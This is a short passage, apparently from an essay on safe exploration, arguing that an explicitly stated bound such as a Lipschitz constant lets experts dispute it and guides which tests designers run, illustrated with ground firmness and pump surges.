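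Designers can know what L means without knowing its value, so the objection from *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* still applies. But knowing what L means at least lets people dispute a proposed value. If the designers state that the ground's firmness changes by at most 2 per metre, a geologist can reply that it changes faster than that at the edge of a frozen crust.

An explicit bound also helps the designers decide what to test. If the bound is that the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second, they can check the pump's rating, ask about pressure surges, and run the pump at full power while the tank is half empty, when a surge would do no harm. A surge during the test would refute the bound, but the bound may still be wrong if none occurs. A team that has never heard of pressure surges may approve the bound without running the test.
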